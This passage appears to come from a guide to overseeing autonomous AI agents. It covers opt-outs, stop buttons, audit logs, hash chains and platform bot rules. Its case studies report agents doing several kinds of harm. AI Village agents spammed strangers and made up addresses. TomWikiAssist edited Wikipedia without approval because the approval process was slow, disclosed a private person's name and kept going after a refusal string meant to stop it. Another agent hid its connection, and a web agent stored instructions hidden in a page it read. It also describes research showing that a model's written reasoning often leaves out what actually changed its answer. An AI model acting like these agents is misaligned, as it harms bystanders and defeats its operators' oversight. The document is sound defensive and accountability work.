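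Marsh can copy the method on a small scale. Before restarting the agent, Marsh first needs a plausible explanation for the accusation, such as a misread table or a line in the persona file that encourages bluntness. After fixing the cause, Marsh can give the agent the same paper 20 times with the posting gateway set to refuse everything, and read the drafts. If they are sound, the agent can return with new keys and a limit of one action a day while Marsh reads every post. FINRA similarly recommends starting new trading strategies at a limited size and expanding only as results come in. If Marsh can't find the cause, or no longer has time to read the posts, the agent should stay off.

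## How other people can stop an agent

An operator who has lost interest in an agent won't work through a six-step shutdown, so other people need ways to stop it. The method they need depends on their complaint. A researcher who is tired of the agent's replies can opt out, so that it stops contacting her but still contacts other people. If it has accused her of fraud, she may want it switched off until somebody has investigated.

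An operator should accept an opt-out without asking for a reason, because it barely affects anyone else. Switching an agent off also affects its readers, so whoever does it should have grounds that others can check. A host has good grounds when an agent breaks the site's rules, but it can stop the agent only on that site. A model provider can stop the agent everywhere, at least until the operator switches to another model. Cutting off the model is therefore a better response to serious abuse than to a dispute over whether a comment on a sleep study was fair.

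### The AI Village emails

The non-profit Sage runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals together. In December 2025 the agents worked for four hours every weekday. On 22 December Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, gave ten agents a week to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

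AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Sage's own page on that week, includes his message and a narrative by a Claude model, with a warning that the narrative may contain errors. According to the narrative, two of the agents sent 35 thank-you emails on the first day. By Christmas Day the tally was 157 acts, with one confirmed warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business. The agents had checked carefully that each email was sent, which is much easier than finding out whether the recipient wanted it.

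The best-known email went to Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the episode from transcripts on Sage's website. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. About six minutes later, it sent him several paragraphs of thanks for Go, the Plan 9 operating system and the UTF-8 text encoding. In the email, the agent named the AI Village and warned that it was an AI system whose conversations appear online, but it offered no way to opt out. Pike responded with a furious public post. The agent had signed the email "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

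Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop." to the email he received. The developer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people isn't kind, and to confirm that it had done so. Abramov's request was more useful, because an opt-out that reaches one agent doesn't stop the other nine. Writing to the agent is also slow, because the village is idle for 20 hours between weekday sessions. Binksmith acknowledges in *How the AI Village works* that the agents often don't read incoming email.

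On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and about half an hour later he also banned code proposals and comments on GitHub. In a reply to Willison, he accepted that Sage should probably have acted sooner, when agents emailed organisations during an earlier project on poverty. Sage had reported in November that Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors, though the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Binksmith thought the Christmas emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. That is probably true of each email, but none of the recipients had agreed to the experiment.

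Willison objected mainly that no human reviewed the emails before they were sent, and Sage has since moved towards his position. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), quoted a wider rule against unsolicited outreach, which also covered posts on websites that hadn't shown any interest in the agents. Sage later required approval for first contact. An agent must submit the recipient and the content, and staff approve the request only if it should provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it at all. Agents can still reply without approval to people who wrote to them first.

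The agents could bypass this gate, because they still have email accounts and, after a refusal, Sage relies on a prompt to keep them from proceeding. Removing the accounts wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as Willison realised, an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could register for free webmail.

### Making an opt-out last

Marsh's agent can't send email, but it could reply to the same researcher several times a day. If she writes to Marsh to opt out, Marsh should add her account to a list in the posting gateway, so that the gateway rejects any reply to her. A note in the agent's memory would be less reliable, because the agent could lose it. Binksmith mentions that an agent in the village will sometimes drop from its memory the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again.

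The list should cover all of an operator's agents, including future ones. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an unsolicited email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous Claude instance with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. If that was true, asking the agent to stop would achieve little, because its task would end within a day and a replacement might have no record of the request.

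People also need to know that they can opt out. In May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy encouraged operators of bots that deliver notices to let people opt out of non-critical ones, and to put the instructions in the notice as well as on the bot's page.

Marsh's disclosure statement goes further and lets researchers opt out of having their work discussed. This is a harmless courtesy for a hobby project, but it would be a poor general rule, because readers benefit from learning that a published paper contains a mistake and the paper's author has a motive to opt out. An operator could reasonably promise to stop contacting a researcher directly while continuing to cover their papers.

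### Wikipedia's stop and block procedure

Volunteers have long used programs called bots to do repetitive work on Wikipedia, so the site has an established way to stop them. Under the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, someone who notices a minor fault writes to the operator on a talk page, the discussion page attached to an account. If the fault is serious, or the operator doesn't answer and the trouble continues, they should first try the stop button that many bots have on their pages, then discuss the problem with the operator. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, they can use the administrators' noticeboard to request a block, but must tell the operator.

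The bot's page must prominently identify the operator's Wikipedia account, and the operator must answer questions promptly and repair any damage. The bot's account should not reply to messages about the bot. Operators can offer email or GitHub as extra ways to reach them, but these can't replace discussion on Wikipedia, because GitHub requires another account and email can reveal who the complainant is.

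The policy suggests one kind of stop control, in which the bot reads a particular wiki page before it acts and stops if somebody has changed the setting there. The bot could still ignore the setting, whereas a block stops it regardless, though only on that site. If Marsh copied the idea, the posting gateway, rather than the model, should read the setting.

Administrators can immediately block a bot that runs without approval. An unapproved bot may have no stop button or listed operator, so a block is often the only part of the procedure that applies to it.

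### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist was an OpenClaw agent, running on Claude, that edited Wikipedia in March 2026 without the approval bots need. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. According to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which relays interviews by 404 Media, Jacobs asked the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. He was worried about mistakes, but after the first few edits he let it work alone and stopped monitoring it closely. He found some of its articles quite strange.

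The agent edited Wikipedia pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it listed Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight among its articles and claimed to have chosen the subjects itself. *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, from the Wikipedia newsletter The Wikipedian, rates the Long Bets article as competent enough to pass a casual check. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

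When an editor asked, the agent admitted that it was an AI. It added a notice to its user page that an AI agent operated the account, and wrote, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add." The bot policy assigns that responsibility to the operator. The agent acknowledged that it had not applied for approval, and later said this was because the process was slow, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026).

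An editor then posted a string of characters designed to make Claude models refuse to continue, and the agent stopped responding. Ilyas Lebleu, another editor, blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot. Less than a week later, Lebleu used the agent's talk page, which a blocked account can usually still edit, to ask what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length the next day and gave the full name of its alleged operator. The Wikipedian reports that it volunteered the name, although the agent complained about being asked who its operator was. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' real identities, and readers of the message couldn't tell whether the name was correct.

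Another editor posted the string again, but this time the agent kept going and wrote a complaint. It described the string as harassment and objected that the editor had called it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot. It also argued that asking who ran it was an attack on a private individual. The block prevented it from filing the complaint on the proper noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing it. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

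After the block, the agent posted on Moltbook and on a blog hosted on GitHub. It called the block "fair" but objected to the editors' questions. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) notes that Jacobs told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The posts are therefore weak evidence of what the agent would have done without him.

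The editors had the better case about disclosing who ran the agent, since the bot policy requires a visible operator. But they needed only the name of a Wikipedia account, and the agent gave them a private person's full name. The agent had a stronger case when it called the string a prompt injection. Anyone can plant such a string, even to stop an agent that is doing useful work, without giving a reason that others can review.

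The string's effect is also hard to judge. Gizmodo reports only that it failed, while The Wikipedian reports that it worked the first time. The timing makes that plausible, but the block that followed definitely stopped the agent from editing articles, and the agent may have had nothing to do on Wikipedia until Lebleu wrote to it. When an account goes quiet, editors can't tell whether the agent has stopped or is waiting for its next run.

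Jacobs didn't much mind the block, but he called the overall response an "overreaction" and objected to the attempts to manipulate the agent and identify him. He expects such agents to become normal and wants editors to deal with them more constructively. He also gave an interview to Nieman Lab, and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* says he thought the community was refusing to face the issue. But he could already have taken a constructive route by applying for approval, listing an account of his own and answering the editors himself.

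Lebleu thought the editors had been lucky that this agent was open about being an agent, because others have a reason to hide it. Lebleu warned in an interview for *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and hidden its connection by routing it through home internet addresses. It stopped editing, and Wikipedia blocked it too. One editor argued that it makes no practical difference whether such an account is an agent or a person pretending to be one. This is right for blocking, because an administrator can judge the edits either way.

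### A stop button for the public

A public stop button would have been useful after MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, but it would also let any of Shambaugh's critics switch off an agent they disliked. This danger is greatest for an agent that reports information that powerful people would prefer to keep quiet, such as court rulings or pollution data.

From April to August 2025, anyone watching the AI Village could post in its agents' group chat. Binksmith recalls that people helped agents that were stuck, but also sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Sage later closed the chat to viewers. A stop button is safer than an open chat because it doesn't have to pass any text to the model, so the person pressing it can stop the agent but can't give it a new task.

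Operators and hosts can limit abuse in several ways, each with a cost.

| Remedy | If the operator is away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One person can pause the agent until the operator lifts the pause | The agent stays off | One hostile person can silence it |
| Several independent complaints pause the agent | The agent stops once enough people complain | A lone victim waits, and one person can open several accounts |
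| A stop applies only to the site where the complaint arose | The agent stops there | It can continue on other sites |

A pause that the operator must lift is the best protection against an abandoned agent, but it is also the easiest to abuse. If Marsh lifts the pause every evening, an opponent can keep the agent from publishing by pressing the button again a minute later. Marsh could ignore further presses from an account whose earlier complaint was groundless, but the opponent could open another account.

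Requiring three complaints makes this harder but delays the stop. If the complaints arrive a day apart, Marsh's agent can take up to 36 more public actions between the first and the third. The delay matters most when the agent has harmed only one person, since nobody else may care enough to complain. It is also difficult to establish that the complainants are independent, especially on a site where other agents hold accounts. The host could count only complaints from accounts that are at least a few months old and have a history of ordinary use.

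A stop limited to one site does less damage when somebody abuses it, and the host's staff are likely to understand the dispute. But such a stop would not have prevented TomWikiAssist's posts on GitHub and Moltbook. Someone whom an agent attacks on several sites would have to complain to each host, unless the operator's posting gateway pauses the agent everywhere when one site suspends it.

A sensible arrangement for Marsh would first block only posts that mention the person who complained. Three complaints from established accounts on one site would pause the agent there until Marsh lifted the pause. If either host suspended the agent, it would pause on both. An agent that publishes flood warnings would need a higher threshold.

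Wikipedia can have a more open stop button because it has other defences. Operators can have the control page protected so that only certain users can change it, and the page's history shows who has changed it. Wikipedia's bot policy also requires a bot that makes an edit at someone's direction to reliably verify that person's identity on Wikipedia and publish their username. The same rule would suit a stop button, with an exception for people who would be in danger if their names were public.

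### Suspending the account but keeping the posts

For a host, suspending an agent's account is usually better than deleting everything the agent wrote, because suspension prevents new posts and preserves the old ones as evidence. The person harmed may need the exact wording and the time of publication to obtain a correction or make a legal claim. Other people may need to find the replies and quotations that spread what the agent wrote. Shambaugh's record of 59 hours of activity also depended on public data about the agent's account.

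Wikipedia normally keeps this kind of evidence even when editors undo a change. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, told Gizmodo that every edit remains visible on an article's history page. Editors turned TomWikiAssist's Long Bets article into a redirect to another page, but its text is still available in the archives.

The host can hide a post that attacks someone or names a private person, put a dated notice in its place, and keep the original with its posting time and account details. An attack can go on harming its target for as long as search engines and other agents can find it, and naming a private person can expose them to harassment. The host should give the target a copy on request and say how long it will keep the original, since they may need months to decide whether to take the matter further.

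## What an audit log should record

An audit log is the operator's record of what an agent saw, decided and did, kept where the agent cannot alter it. A host may keep a suspended agent's posts, but the record of what the agent had read and which instructions it was following has to come from this log.

The log should let someone investigating a complaint find out which run produced the item, what the agent had read by then, which instructions and model it used, whether a human saw the item before publication, and who changed anything afterwards. MJ Rathbun's operator released no such records, so outsiders can't tell who decided on the matplotlib attack.

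### Why the agent's own notes aren't enough

OpenClaw agents already keep notes on what they do, but Bau Lab explains that the agents can edit these plain text files. The notes are meant to help the next run, and an agent may shorten them or leave things out.

Binksmith explains that the AI Village software prompts an agent to choose what to save to its memory after every 40 actions, and that the agent has to rewrite this memory when it grows too long. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* describes one rewrite that went wrong. A Gemini 3.1 agent had noticed that agents on a social network were repeating themselves, and it listed the threads to avoid. When it compressed its memory, it recast the list as a defence against "context collapse within the simulation". Staff found the plainer original in an earlier copy of the memory file.

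An agent's blog and its later explanations of itself are no substitute either, as MJ Rathbun's account of its attack showed.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that the software around the model should write the log, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. For Marsh, the posting gateway can record everything that goes out. A second small program on the same machine can copy each prompt and answer passed between OpenClaw and Anthropic.

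### The fields

For each run, the log should record an identifier, what triggered it and when it started. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of existing agent logs, which found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

The log should record both the model version in the job's settings and the version the provider reports. It should also record a fingerprint, or hash, of the persona file and of the task list. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and even a one-letter change gives a different one.

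The inputs are everything the model received, including strangers' comments and its own memory. The tool calls are the actions it requested. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) logs the action the model proposed separately from the one the software carried out. If the model wrote an accurate quotation and the software cut it in half, Marsh can compare the two records and see that the software needs repair.

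The log must record the exact text the agent sent and the identifier the host gave the post, because a complainant will usually supply only a link. It should also record stops and errors, including pages that failed to load.

An approval field should record the decision, the approver's name, the time and a fingerprint of the approved text, so that a reader can tell which draft the person approved. In a sample log in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), a person reviewing an email asks for a different date, and the agent starts a new draft that the review doesn't cover.

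Separate fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and looked for the safety check that had dealt with it. A plain text search returned 79 matches, including the correct one, while a search of the relevant field returned only the correct one. They designed both the failure and the searches, so real investigations may show a smaller difference.

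### A complete record

Suppose Marsh's agent has attributed to Dr Lind, an invented sleep researcher, a sentence that isn't in her paper. The record of that run is below, with fingerprints shortened to four characters. Copies of the inputs and each file version are stored with it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 2026-10-05-16 |
| Trigger | Scheduled job "new papers", every four hours |
| Start and end | 16:00:02 to 16:04:10, UK time |
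| Software and model | OpenClaw 2026.8.1; Anthropic, "claude-example-1" |
| Persona file | Version 14, fingerprint 7c1e; last editor J. Marsh, 12 September |
| Task list | Version 6, fingerprint b20f; last editor the agent, 3 October |
| Memory at start | Fingerprint 35d4 |
| Inputs | The files above; list of new papers; abstract of Lind's paper; three readers' comments under it |
| Tool calls | Fetch list; open abstract; open full paper; open comments; submit comment; save note |
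| Text proposed and sent | "Lind writes that 'naps make insomnia worse for everyone'. A sample of 42 can't support that." |
| Host's response | Accepted at 16:03:41 as comment 88213 |
| Gateway checks | Lease valid until 21:10; third action of five in 24 hours; Lind not on the opt-out list |
| Human approval | None requested, none given |
| Errors | Full paper timed out at 16:01:20 |
| Stops | None |
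| Memory at end | Fingerprint e65a; new note, "Lind: naps worsen insomnia for everyone" |

Lind sends Marsh a link to the comment that evening. Marsh searches for 88213 and finds the run. The quoted sentence isn't in the abstract, and the full paper never loaded, but one of the readers' comments contains it word for word. The agent had quoted a reader's exaggeration as Lind's words, and no human had seen the quotation before it was published.

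In the stored copies of the task list, Marsh finds that two days earlier the agent had added the line "read the comments under each paper", which Marsh had never seen. The false claim was also saved in a note in the agent's memory, so Marsh searches for later runs that loaded the note and finds that the eight o'clock run repeated the claim on the social network. Marsh now has two posts to correct, a note to delete and a line in the task list to reconsider. The recorder logs each change as a new entry, with the time and Marsh's login, and leaves the old entries unchanged.

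An attacker could also influence an agent through its memory. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later recalled them on other websites.

Lind's complaint was easy to resolve because she pointed to one post from a four-minute run. Without such a pointer, investigators often struggle to find what went wrong. On one collection of failures by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Long transcripts make the search harder, and *Transect* (Pilditch and Voudouris, 2026) describes a test of AI agents on research tasks that produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The paper's software helps people search such transcripts with a model and check the model's interpretation against the original text.

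### How a hash chain exposes changes

Lind has only Marsh's word that the record is genuine. A hash chain makes it harder to alter an entry unnoticed, because each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The recorder calculates an entry's own hash from its content and the previous hash together. Three entries from the run might look like this, with invented hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
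|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:01 Full paper timed out | 0000 | 4f2a |
| 2 | 16:03 Sent comment 88213, no human approval | 4f2a | a8c7 |
| 3 | 16:04 Saved note to memory | a8c7 | d03e |

If an intruder changes "no human approval" in entry 2 to "J. Marsh approved", recalculating the hash of entry 2 gives a different value, such as 2b88. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, a8c7, so the chain is broken between the two entries.

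An intruder would be less likely to be caught changing entry 3, since no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues found this gap when they altered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking the chain alone revealed nine of the edits but not the one to the final entry.

Marsh could still get around the chain. After changing entry 2, Marsh could put 2b88 into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash, which might become 7e15. The three entries would then be consistent with each other. A program could do the same to thousands of entries within moments. Marsh could also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each complainant. In the same tests, the chain alone detected none of the ten cases in which someone had created a second version.

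The operator can address this by giving the latest hash to an outsider. If the outsider received d03e on Monday afternoon and the log's last hash for that afternoon is now 7e15, the log has been changed. The outsider doesn't need to see the entries, and nobody can reconstruct them from the hash.

Marsh could send the hash to a friend, but Lind might suspect the friend of helping. A timestamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the date, would be more convincing. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust, and they estimate that it costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They didn't test it against a timestamping service. Lind and Marsh had no such agreement, but Lind would probably accept an established service, so a blockchain seems unnecessary for a hobby project.

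The gateway should lodge a hash of the log after every run. If it did so only at ten each night, Marsh could read a complaint at six and rewrite all of that afternoon's log entries before the hash was lodged.

A lodged hash proves that the log hasn't changed since the hash was lodged, but not that the log was true or complete. Marsh could have entered a false approval at the time, or posted through a route the recorder doesn't cover. Outsiders can check for some omissions, because every post on the agent's public accounts should have a log entry with the same identifier. For approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, rather than a name typed into a field.

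### Keeping old versions of the agent's files

The recorder should save a full copy of the persona file, the task list and the memory each time one of them changes, because a fingerprint can show that a file has changed, but the old text is needed to see how. It should also note whether the change came through Marsh's login, a tool call by the agent or an OpenClaw upgrade.

Shambaugh published a comparison of MJ Rathbun's persona file with OpenClaw's default one. It shows which lines were added, but not when or by whom. If the agent gradually made the file more combative, dated versions would have given the operator a chance to notice before the attack.

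Programmers usually keep this kind of history with a tool called Git. An agent that runs Git on its own machine can record edits under any author's name and rewrite the history, so the copies should go to the recorder's machine. Bau Lab goes further for one of its agents, Flux, by linking to the agent's files and a dashboard of edits from a public page.

An audit log should include the agent's schedule and the heartbeat's standing instructions. OpenClaw now stores both outside the agent's folder, so a copy of the folder would miss them. If the agent fetches instructions from a website, as agents on Moltbook did, the log should also include the text fetched on each visit.

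An audit log should also record changes to the software. The code and prompts that run the AI Village aren't public, so AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* includes a dated list of changes to prompts, tools, memory and models. AI Digest asks researchers to read the list before drawing conclusions about how the agents' behaviour has developed, since an apparent change of character may come from an edited prompt.

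### What a model's written reasoning is worth

The log shows that a stranger's comment was in the agent's input, but not why the agent credited the comment to Lind. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Marsh might find the line "the author's claim about naps is too strong" there and use it as a lead to look for the source of the claim.

An agent's logged reasoning would be weak proof of what caused its action. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints towards particular answers, including hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier research with the same types of hint had found a rate of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

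Exam questions with planted hints are quite different from posts about sleep research. The exact rates also depend on how researchers judge an acknowledgement, and three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a case in which a model's knowledge of a real person overrode the user's explicit request, and the reasoning showed no sign of this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which a model wrongly calculated the side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change.

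An agent's public explanation of itself is probably even less reliable than its reasoning text. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and only 28.6% of the final answers.

Researchers disagree on whether a log should include the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy problems, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Cheng and colleagues include it in their proposed record of decisions. Keeping it seems worthwhile where the contract allows, in a separate field labeled as the model's own account.

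Marsh can get better evidence by extending the test for a safe restart, with 20 blocked runs on the stored inputs and 20 more on the same inputs without the readers' comments. If the false quotation keeps appearing in the first set and never in the second, the comments were almost certainly part of the cause, whether or not they appear in the agent's reasoning. The test is possible only because the log holds the complete inputs and the model version, and only while the provider still offers that version.

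### Who can read the log

The AI Village shows how much outsiders can learn from public transcripts. When Willison investigated the email to Rob Pike, he couldn't easily find the episode on the site's replay page, so he saved the data the page loads and had an AI coding tool extract the relevant entries.

Willison learned that the agent had needed four computer sessions to send the email. After each of the first three, the agent noted that it had not yet sent it. After the fourth, it confirmed that its count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. It had already emailed Guido van Rossum and Anders Hejlsberg, another designer of programming languages, that morning, and was considering three more people. Willison found all this out within a day of the email and without Sage's help.

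Even these transcripts need checking. The agent labelled Christmas Day as day 268 of the project, but it is day 265 on the replay page. AI Digest warns researchers that agents sometimes misreport events and advises them to compare an agent's account with the screenshots.

Publishing everything also exposes people who never agreed to take part. Pike's email address was in the data, and Willison removed it before publishing the entries. By the time the warning in the agent's email reached Pike, his address was already in the transcript.

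AI Digest shares more data, but under stricter conditions. Researchers must apply for the full dataset, which has about 1.14 million computer actions, and agree not to try to identify anyone in it. The organisation removes passwords and some screenshots with personal information, and leaves most other text unchanged. It holds back the exact prompts but may share them with vetted researchers.

Letting only chosen investigators read the log protects privacy better, but their findings then depend heavily on what the operator hands over. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps, and METR believes this greatly strengthened the report. Redwood Research, an AI safety group involved in the investigation, reports that important information was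 still redacted from the published account.

For an agent like Marsh's, a public index could list each run's time, trigger, model, file versions, errors and posts, and whether a human approved them. Anyone named in a post could ask for the full record of that post, with other people's names masked. The host's abuse team, a court or an investigator acceptable to both sides could see everything relevant to a serious complaint. Lind would then get the abstract, the record of the failed download and the reader's comment without the username.

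A hash chain can let an operator disclose some log entries and keep the rest private if the chain covers only the entries' fingerprints and the recorder encrypts the contents of each entry with a separate key. The operator can then give an investigator the keys to, for example, three entries out of a thousand. The investigator can check those three against the lodged hash and see how many others remain encrypted, so the operator can't remove an awkward entry from the middle without detection.

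Even if a log stores only the fingerprint of an email address, someone who suspects the address is there can calculate its fingerprint and look for a match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key.

### How long to keep it

Complaints may arrive months after a post, so operators have reason to keep records for a long time. But the log also contains other people's comments, including some they may have since deleted, and a large collection of these is a liability if someone steals it.

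Apart from any legal duty, Marsh could delete inputs after 90 days if they led to no public action, and keep the record of each post until a year after the post is taken down. If someone complained, Marsh would suspend deletion for the runs concerned. Shah and Kathrotia add that an operator must keep any session text that fed into the agent's memory for as long as the memory lasts. Otherwise, Marsh might find the note about Lind next spring and have no way to learn where it came from.

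Deleting an entry would break the chain. If the contents are encrypted, Marsh can destroy the key instead, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the fingerprint in place. If the entry's key could be recalculated from a master key, Marsh also has to re-encrypt the entries that should be kept under a new master key, then destroy the old one. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this counts as erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because the remaining details might still identify someone.

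## What platforms require

A host's rules can override an operator's plans for an audit log. Marsh meant to keep strangers' comments for 90 days, but X's *Developer Guidelines* require developers to delete material from X within 24 hours if the user or X asks them to, or if X removes it. A developer who loses access to X's API must delete all X data within ten business days. That deadline is awkward because X may well cut off an agent after a complaint, when investigators most need the log. If Marsh's agent posts on X, Marsh should give each comment from X its own encryption key in the log and store the agent's drafts, which didn't come from X, separately.

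### The hosts compared

The entries for X below come from its own pages, and those for Wikipedia come mostly from the May 2024 version of its bot policy. The entries for Reddit and Moltbook rely on press accounts. Hosts marked "not checked", such as Bluesky, Mastodon and GitHub, may still have strict rules, and an operator should read them before opening an account.

| Host | Does it allow autonomous agents? | Is prior approval needed? | Is a label required? | Must a responsible human be linked? | What does it bar? | What is the sanction? |
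|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes, for informational posts | Yes, for AI-written replies | Yes, plus a notice in the bio | Yes, through a human-managed account | Unsolicited replies and messages, duplicate posts, automatic likes, automation outside the API | Less visibility, suspension, loss of API access |
| Reddit | Yes, if the automation follows its rules | Developers register for the label | Yes, "[App]" | No rule found | Spam; communities may add their own rules | Human check, removal |
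| Wikipedia | Only bots with approved tasks | Yes, for each task | Yes, on the bot's page and usually in its name | Yes, through the operator's account | Most model-written article text, unsupervised edits that need judgement | Block, possible sanctions for the operator |
| Moltbook | Yes, the site exists for them | No rule found | No rule found | Yes in January 2026, by public tweet; later procedure not checked | Users under 13 | No rule found |
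| Bluesky | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mastodon (one large server) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| GitHub | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### X's written rules

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow automated posts for "entertainment, informational, or novelty purposes". An account that summarises new research papers easily qualifies. It may not automatically post about trending topics, publish near-duplicates or like other people's posts. It must also use the API, because scripting the website can lead to permanent suspension.

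The *Developer Guidelines* add four duties that matter for an agent. The operator must turn on an "Automated" label, state in the bio that the account is a bot and who runs it, and link it to a human-managed account. The agent must also stop if a user says "stop", and X tells developers to detect common opt-out phrases. In X's examples, a company name or another account's handle is enough to identify the operator, so a hobbyist may not have to publish a legal name. According to X's *About automated account labels*, turning on the label also links the bot to its manager's account so that everyone can see who is in charge.

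X's pages are not entirely consistent about labels. According to the page on labels, the *Automation rules* require them, but the April 2026 version of those rules doesn't mention them. The page also describes the label as appearing after an account accepts an invitation to a test group. An operator would still be wise to treat the label as compulsory, since the *Developer Guidelines* clearly require it.

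It is also unclear whether ordinary AI-written posts need X's approval. The *Automation rules* require "prior written and explicit approval" for any AI reply bot but set no such condition for ordinary posts. The *Developer Guidelines* put the approval requirement under the heading "AI-Generated Content & Replies", which could cover every post a model writes. The requirement seems more likely to cover only replies, because the warning under that heading mentions only those. An operator who is applying for approval anyway can ask X to cover both posts and replies.

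X has a machine-readable mark for AI material, but X's *Create or Edit Post* limits it to posts that contain AI-generated media. An agent that posts only text therefore has to put any notice for an individual post in the text itself.

### The February 2026 limit on replies

Under the written rules, an automated account may reply to someone who has asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, for example by replying to one of the account's posts. It may send only one reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. Following the account doesn't count as consent.

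On 23 February 2026, X restricted replies made through its API. A program can now reply only if the author of the original post has "summoned" its account by mentioning it or quoting one of its posts, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese version of X's change log. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* reports that X was responding to spam, often written by language models, that programs were inserting into conversations. The restriction does not affect ordinary posts.

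The limit applies to the plans that hobbyists and small companies buy online, but not to Enterprise customers. X encourages anyone who needs to reply without being mentioned or quoted to consider upgrading. Enterprise customers can technically send such replies, but X's written ban on unsolicited replies still applies to them.

The *Automation rules* also allow automated quote posts, but this is of little use to hobbyists because in April X removed quote posts, likes and follows from the cheaper plans' API. X also set new prices of 1.5 cents for a post and 20 cents for a post with a link, and kept the price of a summoned reply at one cent. If the hobbyist's agent made all 18 of its daily public actions as posts on X, thirty days would cost $8.10 without links and $108 with a link in each. The higher price gives an operator a reason to leave out the link to the paper, even though readers need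 it to check the summary.

### The warning from X's head of product

Nikita Bier, X's head of product, gave a much stricter description of the rules in February 2026. Social Media Today quotes his warning that X would probably suspend an account and "all associated accounts" if "a human is not tapping on the screen", even if the owner was only experimenting. Taken literally, this would cover every scheduled account, including the weather bots that X's guidelines list as acceptable.

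Bier also wrote that X wanted to support legitimate agents but would need time to do so properly. He recommended that people wait to connect their bots, but said they could use the official API if it was critical. The API exception removes most of the conflict. His warning makes sense as a description of what X would do to agents that operate the app or website as a person would, which the written rules also prohibit.

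X's threat to suspend associated accounts is harder to reconcile with its rules. X requires operators to link the agent to a human-managed account, and that link would make the account easy to find if X suspended the agent by mistake. An operator who hides the connection breaks the rules but may be less likely to have that account suspended. X could fix this by promising not to suspend a linked account unless its owner has broken a rule.

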